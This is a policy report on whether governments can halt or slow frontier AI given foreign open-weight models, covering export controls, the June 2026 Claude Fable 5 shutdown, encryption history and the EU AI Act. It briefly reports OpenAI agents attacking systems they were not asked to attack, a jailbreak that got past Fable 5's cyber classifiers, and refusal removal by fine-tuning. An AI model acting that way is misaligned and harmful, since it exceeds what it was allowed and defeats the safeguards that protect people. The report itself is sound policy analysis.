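# Can national policy halt or slow frontier AI when open-weight models come from abroad?

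## What it would mean to halt or slow frontier AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The same model can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the leading ones. Chinese developers trail them by some months and publish many of their models for anyone to download. A government that wants to stop or slow frontier AI therefore has to consider both how its rules affect the companies it can regulate and what happens in countries outside its control.

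In the autumn of 2026 the heads of two leading AI developers asked for limits on their own industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gave two reasons in September. AI models had begun to help build their successors (recursive self-improvement), sharply speeding up progress since the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems they had not been asked to attack. On 30 November he called for a "speed limit", and within hours OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Both companies had already held back some of their work. OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, and that its own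 pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Senior Chinese figures then rejected the calls at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, a member of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "Development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

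### From chips to customers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a frontier model into stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large amount of text, images and other data. In pretraining, they feed the data to a neural network, a mesh of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units whenever the network makes a mistake. These strengths are the weights, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model. Pretraining uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The developer then trains the model further on chosen examples, rewards it for good outputs and tests it between rounds. Finally, the developer connects the model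 to other software, such as a chat window, filters and web search, and deploys it within the company or to outside customers. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch.

A state can step in at six points along this path.

| Point of control | What a state can do there | What goes on regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Refuse export licences; limit sales or rental of chips | Work on chips that developers already have |
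| Training run | Require approval, or forbid runs above a set amount of compute | Use of finished models; smaller experiments |
| Internal use | Forbid or delay a developer's own use of a new model | Research by staff, with older models to help them |
| Access | Order a developer to switch a model off or to serve only some users | Training and internal use |
| Publication of weights | Require a test or a licence before release | Use of every copy already downloaded |
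| Use by customers | Forbid firms or agencies at home to use a given model | Use abroad; development everywhere |

Regulators can prevent more by acting early, but they have less information. Nobody can test a model before training it, and new abilities sometimes emerge without warning. A regulator who waits for test results knows far more, but by then the weights exist, the developer may already be using them, and a thief could copy them.

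Pretraining accounts for a shrinking share of frontier developers' compute, though its need for so many chips at once makes it seem the natural stage to regulate. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI who studies AI development and regulation in China, cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their combined compute. Pretraining took 67% in early 2024 and was projected to fall to 7% by late 2026, while the training that follows it was projected to rise from about 5% to 55%. A law that covered only pretraining would therefore miss most of this compute. Developers have also learned to spread training over several data centres, so monitoring large single sites has become less reliable.

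Amodei's proposals for American legislation would cover more stages of a model's development and use. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he would require companies to assess risks before each new training run, before internal use and before commercial release. He would also let a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Internal use is probably the hardest of these stages to police because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, outsiders know least about the systems that companies run only for themselves.

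### Halt, pause, pacing and delayed release

People who want to "slow AI down" may want any of four things. A halt stops the development of more capable models indefinitely. A pause stops a specified part of development for a set time or until the developer meets a condition. Pacing deliberately slows the growth of capability without stopping it. A delay in release postpones public access to a model but does not slow the growth of capability.

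Amodei favours pacing, which "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are large, and that he believes developers can build it safely. His case for slowing down depends on what developers would do with the time. When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because that year's models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control, much as experiments on bacteria reveal little about human psychology. Current models do show such behaviour, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. On this view a limited delay can succeed, but someone who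 doubts that developers will solve the problem in a year or two does not have this reason to be content with pacing.

OpenAI's proposal is harder to classify. It would let developers pass each capability threshold only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. That amounts to a pause of unknown length, which would become a halt if no developer could meet the condition.

Delayed release is the easiest of the four to mistake for a stronger measure. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes limits on development inputs, such as compute or the use of AI to automate research, from a rule that makes companies hold finished models back longer for testing. Only the limits on inputs count as pacing. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, whose own company builds frontier models,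 endorsed Amodei's call but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, which is closer to delayed release. Withholding a model can keep it from criminals, but it does little about recursive self-improvement, since a developer that keeps a model to itself for six months can use it during that time to build the next one.

A company or a state can pursue any of these aims alone or with others. Under Amodei's plan, Anthropic first admits outside evaluators on its own initiative, companies in democratic countries then agree on common standards and limits, and finally their governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Each step includes more of the world's developers but makes compliance harder to check. Some agreements between competing companies also raise legal difficulties that only a government can remove.

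Someone who opposes pausing alone might still support a joint pause. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that if Amodei's worry is that China would continue, he should say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. If Amodei would still oppose one, his opposition has to rest on his other reasons, and Mowshowitz finds no explanation in Amodei's essay of why Anthropic can expect to build such systems safely.

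### Hosted and open-weight models

With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can monitor or refuse requests, close an account, fix a fault for all users at once, or switch the model off. A government with authority over the developer can therefore restrict how anyone uses the model, including users abroad.

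An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes for download. Most are not fully open source, because the developer keeps the training data and training process private. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer see who uses the model or for what, trace misuse to its source, or limit who has access. The developer can issue a corrected version, but it helps only the users who choose to install it.

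A developer can release the weights of a hosted model at any time, but it cannot recall them afterward, because other people will have copied the file. Deleting the original leaves those copies intact. The developer often cannot identify who holds them, and the holders' governments may see no reason to act. A court order against the developer after release would not remove the copies either.

The safeguards inside the file do not last well either. A few steps of further training can often stop a model from refusing harmful requests. One skilled team can do this and publish the altered version for users who lack the skill to do it themselves. Running and modifying the largest models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. The need for computing power also means that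 chip controls remain partly useful after a model is published.

The framework was published by Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that has a stake in the question because it publishes its own models. They leave loss of control out of their list of risks because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse. That is a large omission for anyone who wants a halt because of loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reaches the same conclusion as the framework on irreversibility. Both also describe benefits of open weights, which a government gives up if it forbids publication: researchers can examine the models, hospitals or banks can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and poorer countries can adapt a strong model without paying to train one.

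The last chance to act comes just before a developer publishes a model's weights. Z.AI made some use of this chance with GLM-5.3, which it showed to vetted security partners before publishing the weights.

### The race argument

The commonest objection to a national slowdown runs as follows.

1. One country, in practice the United States, restricts its developers, and their progress slows or stops.
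2. The other country, in practice China, does not, and its developers continue at their old speed.
3. The lead shrinks to nothing. (The lead is the time, in months, between one country's best model and the other country's first model to match it.)
4. The best models now come from the unrestricted country, and the restriction has bought only the time that the lead allowed.

Suppose both countries have been advancing at the same speed, with one *L* months ahead, and the leader now slows to a fraction *s* of its old speed. The gap closes by 1 − *s* months every month, so the follower catches up after *L*/(1 − *s*) months. With a lead of seven months, roughly the average that ChinaTalk quotes from the research organisation Epoch AI, the follower catches up in seven months if the leader halts and in fourteen if it continues at half speed. In both cases the world's best model is then seven months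 behind where it would otherwise have been, because the leader makes only seven months of progress in fourteen months at half speed. The government can therefore choose how quickly to use up the lead, but it cannot delay the frontier by more than seven months.

Politicians and developers draw different conclusions from this. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September that a moratorium was impossible without losing the competitive edge to China. Amodei accepts the same reasoning but argues that democracies can slow down by as much as they are ahead, and should try to get further ahead so that they can slow down more. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and found nobody with a clear answer. If the implicit answer is always "further", democracies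 will never use their lead to slow down.

Open weights can make a restriction fail sooner. If a government blocks a domestic model to keep an ability such as advanced hacking out of general circulation, the block loses most of its effect once a foreign developer publishes a model with the same ability, even if American models are well ahead by then. The same release matters less to a government trying to prevent the next, more capable generation, because publishing an existing model does not by itself advance the frontier.

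All this assumes that the follower's speed doesn't depend on the leader's, and there are good reasons to doubt that. Developers who are behind can train their models on the outputs of a better one (distillation), copy published methods, buy training data after its price has fallen, or steal. These methods yield less when the leader has less to copy. In the arithmetic above, if the leader drops to half speed and this slows the follower to three quarters, parity takes 28 months instead of fourteen and the delay doubles to fourteen months. If the follower slows as much as the leader does, it never catches up. Distillation also requires a stronger model to learn from, so a follower cannot use it to move past the frontier. Mowshowitz similarly doubts that China would push the frontier very far after catching up.

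The open-weight version of the argument also assumes that the other country will keep publishing its models. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight today, but a company or its government can decide not to release the next one. If China kept its best models to itself, it might still win a race, but it would no longer be supplying the world with copies that nobody can withdraw.

Finally, the argument assumes that only force could influence the other country, but Chinese developers still depend heavily on foreign chips. After the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers, the developer of the GLM models pushed back its release calendar, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Persuasion may also have some effect. In Hong Kong, Gao rejected a general slowdown but accepted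 restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals, and the panellists there saw scope for safety cooperation with Washington.

Pressure and persuasion can also interfere with each other. Amodei wants talks with Beijing, but he also wants limits on chips and chipmaking equipment and stronger measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Chinese experts Qi cites saw both sides of the American debate over slowing down as part of a common effort to contain China.

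## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

In June 2026 a US government order cut off all users' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, one of which was among the world's most capable models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order in a letter to Anthropic three days after the two models launched. Anthropic offered both only as hosted models, so it could switch them off worldwide the same evening. The order was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

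### From launch to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was the first model of its class released to the general public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). To stop people using it for cyberattacks, Anthropic ran it alongside classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look like work on an attack.

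Within days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round such safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, telephoned the Trump administration on Thursday 11 June, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. Officials had reason to take his warning seriously, because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

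Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday. From then on, the company needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quoted the letter from a copy that Bloomberg News had seen. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

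Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Many customers also use their own software to send requests to a model, so a foreign employee might use Fable without logging in to an Anthropic product. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone and left its other models running. Firms that had built Fable into their systems could lose service even if all their staff were American.

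### The stated reason and the terms of return

Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restriction, and a Commerce spokesperson declined to comment. The public accounts came from the two sides. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that the administration acted only after Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had turned up a few minor, previously known flaws.

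Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models, and every one could produce the exploit that Amazon's researchers had obtained, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order denied foreigners an ability that a Chinese model already gave them. The government may still have feared that a technique that got past the classifiers once could be extended to the stronger abilities they block. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Fable is the same model with more safeguards.

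A third explanation came from an official who told the news site Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security, perhaps within weeks. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, which quotes the official, argues that the administration wanted Fable off the market for Americans too, and used export law because it knew Anthropic could comply only by shutting the model down. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick let a list of firms and agencies use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees. This fits Transformer's argument fairly well, since a government worried mainly about nationality would be unlikely to start by restoring access for foreign employees.

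Some observers suspected that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. The Department of War had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability. Because the government had not published its reasons, outsiders could not tell whether the order was a safety measure or a punishment.

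MeriTalk reported that American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, and these then go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company also committed to giving designated government partners early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, sharing news of serious jailbreaks quickly, setting aside staff and computing power for joint research, and working towards a common security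 standard for the industry. According to Anthropic, government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined both the new safeguards and those in place when the order arrived, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The proposed standard is voluntary. Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* reports that President Trump had set up another voluntary program by executive order ten days before the shutdown, under which the government vets new models for up to a month before release. After June, however, developers knew that if they declined to take part, Commerce might issue a similar order against them. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, DW reported.

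### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises this power through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule, by sending it a private letter that lawyers call an "is informed" letter. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains, but none had covered every foreigner in the world.

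Lutnick's choice of legal provisions made this breadth harder to defend. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that one section he cited covers military-intelligence users from specified countries, including Russia and China, yet he applied it to all nationalities and named no military-intelligence use. He also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which fits the order better.

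A "foreign person" under the regulations is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or an organisation incorporated outside the United States. A German engineer working in Seattle on a temporary visa is a foreign person, but would not be if she had a green card. Sending or taking an item out of the country is an export. So is releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law calls a "deemed export" and treats as a shipment to that person's home country. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from the deemed-export rule because of its effect on American business.

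These definitions fit model weights well enough. A company that sends the weights file abroad exports it, and one that gives the file to a foreign employee probably releases it. But a Fable user receives only answers, not the file. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item, or having potential access to technology, is not necessarily a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Rozenshtein adds that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The House evidently thought that existing law did not already cover such use.

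Commerce could answer that users with access to a model can copy it through distillation, as Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release of the source code, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make chat access a release of the model.

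Commerce might also treat some of the model's answers as exports. "Technology" in the regulations includes information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so detailed help with a controlled hacking tool might qualify. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify blocking all access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which was in dispute. Lutnick's letter also named the two models rather than any kind of answer.

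Judging by the text of the regulations, the case against the order looks stronger than the case for it. It may still be hard to win in court, because the 2018 act exempts export decisions from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies. One customer, a company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its authority, and Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week later. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that if BIS can regulate remote access under present law, it may be able to regulate a wide range of cloud services that export controls have never covered.

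### Published weights and the Diffusion Rule

The regulations generally don't cover published technology and software. Something is published if it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further, for example because it was posted for anyone to download. The exclusion protects free access to information, as does the First Amendment to the US Constitution. It is also practical, because a licence requirement can't keep a foreigner from a file that is already on a public website.

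Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have relied on this exclusion because its models were so widely available, but that seems doubtful, since Anthropic had sold access to Fable without ever publishing the weights. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the company's better one, that chatting with a model gives the user none of the underlying technology and so exports nothing. If that is right, offering the chat doesn't publish the technology either. An open-weight model fits the exclusion far more easily.

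Commerce had no working control on model weights in June 2026, because the Trump administration had dropped the one it inherited. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created a control category, 4E091, for the weights of certain closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. The category covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and excluded published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises that exclusion for leaving most open development outside the controls. Companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule (WilmerHale, *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused*, 2025), and BIS told its officers not to enforce it while the formal rescission was pending (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds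 Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025).

The rule also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, even above the threshold, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes. This makes sense, because requiring a licence for a closed model achieves little if foreigners can download a better one. But the rule would have covered fewer models after each strong open-weight release, apparently even one from China, so a foreign developer could have lifted American controls on some American models by publishing a stronger one.

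### What the order reached

The order stopped customers from using two models, Fable and Mythos, for 18 days. They could still use OpenAI's released models, Anthropic's older ones and every Chinese model. Lutnick did not forbid Anthropic to train new models, and the company's American staff could keep using both Fable and Mythos in their research. Foreign staff could not use them until the 26 June letter, and Rozenshtein warned that such a rule might shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the fault. If the order slowed research at all, it most likely did so by restricting foreign staff. A permanent rule could slow it more, since American developers depend heavily on foreign talent.

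The order took the models offline within hours, although the evidence for it was disputed. It did very little to slow frontier AI, and apart from the rule on foreign staff, it did not target the work that makes the next model stronger. It could work so quickly only because one company held the weights. If Anthropic had published them on 9 June, the letter that came three days later could not have recalled them.

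The order hurt customers who lost a service overnight, programmers whose harmless requests the new classifier now interrupts, and Anthropic, which had filed confidentially a few weeks earlier to sell shares to the public. It also showed foreign customers that the US government can take a hosted American model offline in an evening, which gives them a reason to prefer a model they can download and keep, whoever made it.

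An essay in Lawfare rejects both the belief that the United States can capture most of the gains from AI by keeping its best models to itself and the belief that it cannot regulate AI at home because China will not. The June order bears more on the second belief, since the United States restricted a leading model at home without waiting for China. But 18 days is too short to show how much of its lead the United States would lose under a lasting restriction.

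### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to control the export of something people can copy at almost no cost. Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the State Department licensed strong encryption as a munition, largely so that American intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign communications. Companies could usually export only products with keys short enough, often 40 bits, that a determined attacker could try every possible one. In August 1995 a French researcher used this method to break a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days.

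In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program meant to bring strong encryption to anyone with a home computer. Copies soon turned up abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book. The government did not claim the power to license printed books, so people could lawfully carry the code abroad on paper. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

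In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in court after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had written. He argued that source code is speech and that the government may not require a licence to speak. A federal district court agreed, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the result two to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion, without firm deadlines or review by a judge. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing, so the panel's decision never became binding precedent. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

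At the same time, the controls were losing their commercial rationale. Export law has long considered foreign availability, since a licence serves little purpose when buyers can get a comparable product elsewhere. President Clinton exempted encryption from this test in 1996, when he moved commercial products from the State Department's control to Commerce's. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries. American firms complained that the rules cost them sales without keeping strong encryption from anyone. The government relented in January 2000, letting companies export retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a one-time review. Anyone could also post source code online after notifying the government of its address.

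Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, concludes from such history that controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods. That is fair, but the encryption controls did have an effect for most of a decade, because ordinary users relied on whatever encryption came with their browser. The controls also did lasting harm, since researchers found in 2015 that many websites still accepted the old weakened keys and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

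Open-weight models resemble PGP in the ways that defeated the export controls. The weights are a file that anyone can copy, and a licensing rule for American exporters does not stop a foreigner from making and publishing a similar one. The exclusion for published material gives weights less protection than it seems to, because Commerce could try to remove them from it, as the government did with encryption software in the 1990s. Commerce would then face Bernstein's free-speech argument, and it would still have no power over a developer that publishes from China.

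Frontier models differ from encryption software in how people make and use them. A good mathematician with an ordinary computer could write strong encryption, so new suppliers could appear anywhere. Few organisations can train a frontier model, and all of them need large numbers of specialised chips. A home computer could run PGP, but the largest models need expensive hardware even once downloaded. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, therefore argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, "but only at the right chokepoints". Hosted models differ even more from PGP because their developers can switch them off, which Zimmermann could not do when users ran their own copies of his program.

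Delay also matters more for AI models than it did for ciphers. A sound cipher from the early 1990s was still secure ten years later, so one leaked copy was enough to defeat the control for good. A frontier model falls behind within months, so a licensing rule that kept each new model from rivals for half a year would still delay them, even if every model eventually leaked.

The free speech claim is weaker for weights than it was for Bernstein's code. People write source code and other people read it, which is why the judges could treat it as a way of expressing ideas. A training algorithm sets the weights, and nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers. But researchers do study weights and build on them, and a developer who publishes them is sharing results much as Bernstein wanted to. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question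 open but still recommends that any licensing system for weights include First Amendment protections. The Ninth Circuit panel's complaints in 1999 suggest that these would be narrow grounds for refusal, a deadline for officials and an appeal to a judge. Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no grounds and applied "until further notice".

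## Laws that can block a model: the EU AI Act and American bills

Lutnick could take two models offline in an evening because export law let him decide the grounds and the duration. A legislature can instead set both in advance, as the European Union has done. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to make a developer withdraw a frontier model from the European market. No American legislature has enacted a comparable power, but several bills in Congress would create one, and some would also cover training.

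### What the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Offering weights for download and selling access over the internet both count. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough that a failure or misuse could do harm across the Union. The Act presumes systemic risk when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, since nobody can measure the risk directly. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

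Developers of these models must test them for misuse, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Open models get a partial exemption from the Act's basic duties. If a developer publishes the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share them, it need not write the technical documentation that other developers must give regulators and business customers. It must still respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains, so an open-weight developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP has the same duties as OpenAI.

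The AI Act requires a developer outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before offering a model there. The representative keeps the required documents and answers the Commission's questions. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the Commission why.

### The Commission's powers and their first use

The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules in stages. It can demand documents and, if they leave doubts, test the model itself or hire experts to test it. If the tests raise serious concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from sale or recall it. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever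 is higher, so the limit is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million.

The strongest measures all apply to the European market, so a developer that had to withdraw a model from Europe could still sell it elsewhere and train its successor.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. One set of requests covered safety, security and outside testing. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients, though the Commission named none. OpenAI and Anthropic also received requests.

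After OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems, a journalist asked the Commission on 11 September whether the Act was any use in such cases. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). No recall or fine is known to have followed by early December. The Commission has so far used its power to request information, and such a request is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

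### A Chinese open-weight model above the line

Suppose a Chinese developer trains a model on 55 trillion tokens (fragments of text), and the model uses 60 billion of its weights to process each one. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, so the total is 6 × (60 × 10^9) × (55 × 10^12), or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the European threshold. The developer publishes the weights on Hugging Face, the main public library of models. It appoints no representative and ignores an order to withdraw the model.

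The Commission can fine the developer, and it can collect the money in Europe if the company sells hosted access there or has a European subsidiary. A company that only gives the weights away may have no European assets, and a Chinese court is unlikely to collect the fine. The Commission might also struggle to prove that the model exceeds the compute threshold. Training compute depends on the number of weights, which anyone can count in the published file, and on the amount of training text, which only the developer knows.

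The Commission has less power over hosts, because the Act's duties fall on providers, and a website that only stores a model's file is not a provider. National authorities could try using the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which lets them order a host to remove illegal content. They would have to persuade a court that weights offered in defiance of the Commission are illegal content, and no court appears to have considered this. If they won, Hugging Face would probably comply, since it does business in Europe, but a Chinese site offering the same file might not.

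The law is much easier to enforce against European businesses. A company that builds a product on the model answers to national authorities, which can order a dangerous product off the market. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that retrains the model with more than a third of the original compute, here about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, becomes a model provider itself. So does a company that puts the model into a product for the EU market after the original developer has clearly excluded the EU from its distribution. A Chinese developer could therefore pass its duties to European customers by adding a sentence to its licence that excludes the EU. Most banks and hospitals would choose another model rather than take on those duties.

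The order would leave existing copies in place. The Act does not make it an offence to possess one, and its duties for users do not cover purely personal use. Someone who uses the model for a cyberattack is already breaking more serious laws. The order would thus take the model away from law-abiding European firms but leave it with nearly everyone else, including its developer, who could use it to build the next model.

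### Italy's block on DeepSeek

Italy tried something similar on a small scale in January 2025, under data protection law. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just published R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and its free chat app was spreading quickly. On 28 January the Italian data protection authority asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored them. The app disappeared from the Italian Apple and Google stores the next day. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data immediately.

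New users could no longer get the app from the usual stores, but many people could still reach the website. The order did not cover the weights, which Italians could still download from Hugging Face and run without sending any data to China. The American company Perplexity was already offering R1 from its own servers. The authority had no reason to object to either, since it was concerned about personal data going to DeepSeek. The same order would have done very little to help a regulator worried about what the model itself could do.

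DeepSeek later cooperated with Italy's competition authority in a separate case. The authority had objected that the company gave users too little warning of false answers, and it closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings. Even a developer that denies a country's authority may cooperate later if it wants customers there and the demand is easy to meet.

### American state laws

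California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model when they release it, and protect employees who raise concerns. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, but it cannot order the developer to stop training or withhold a model.

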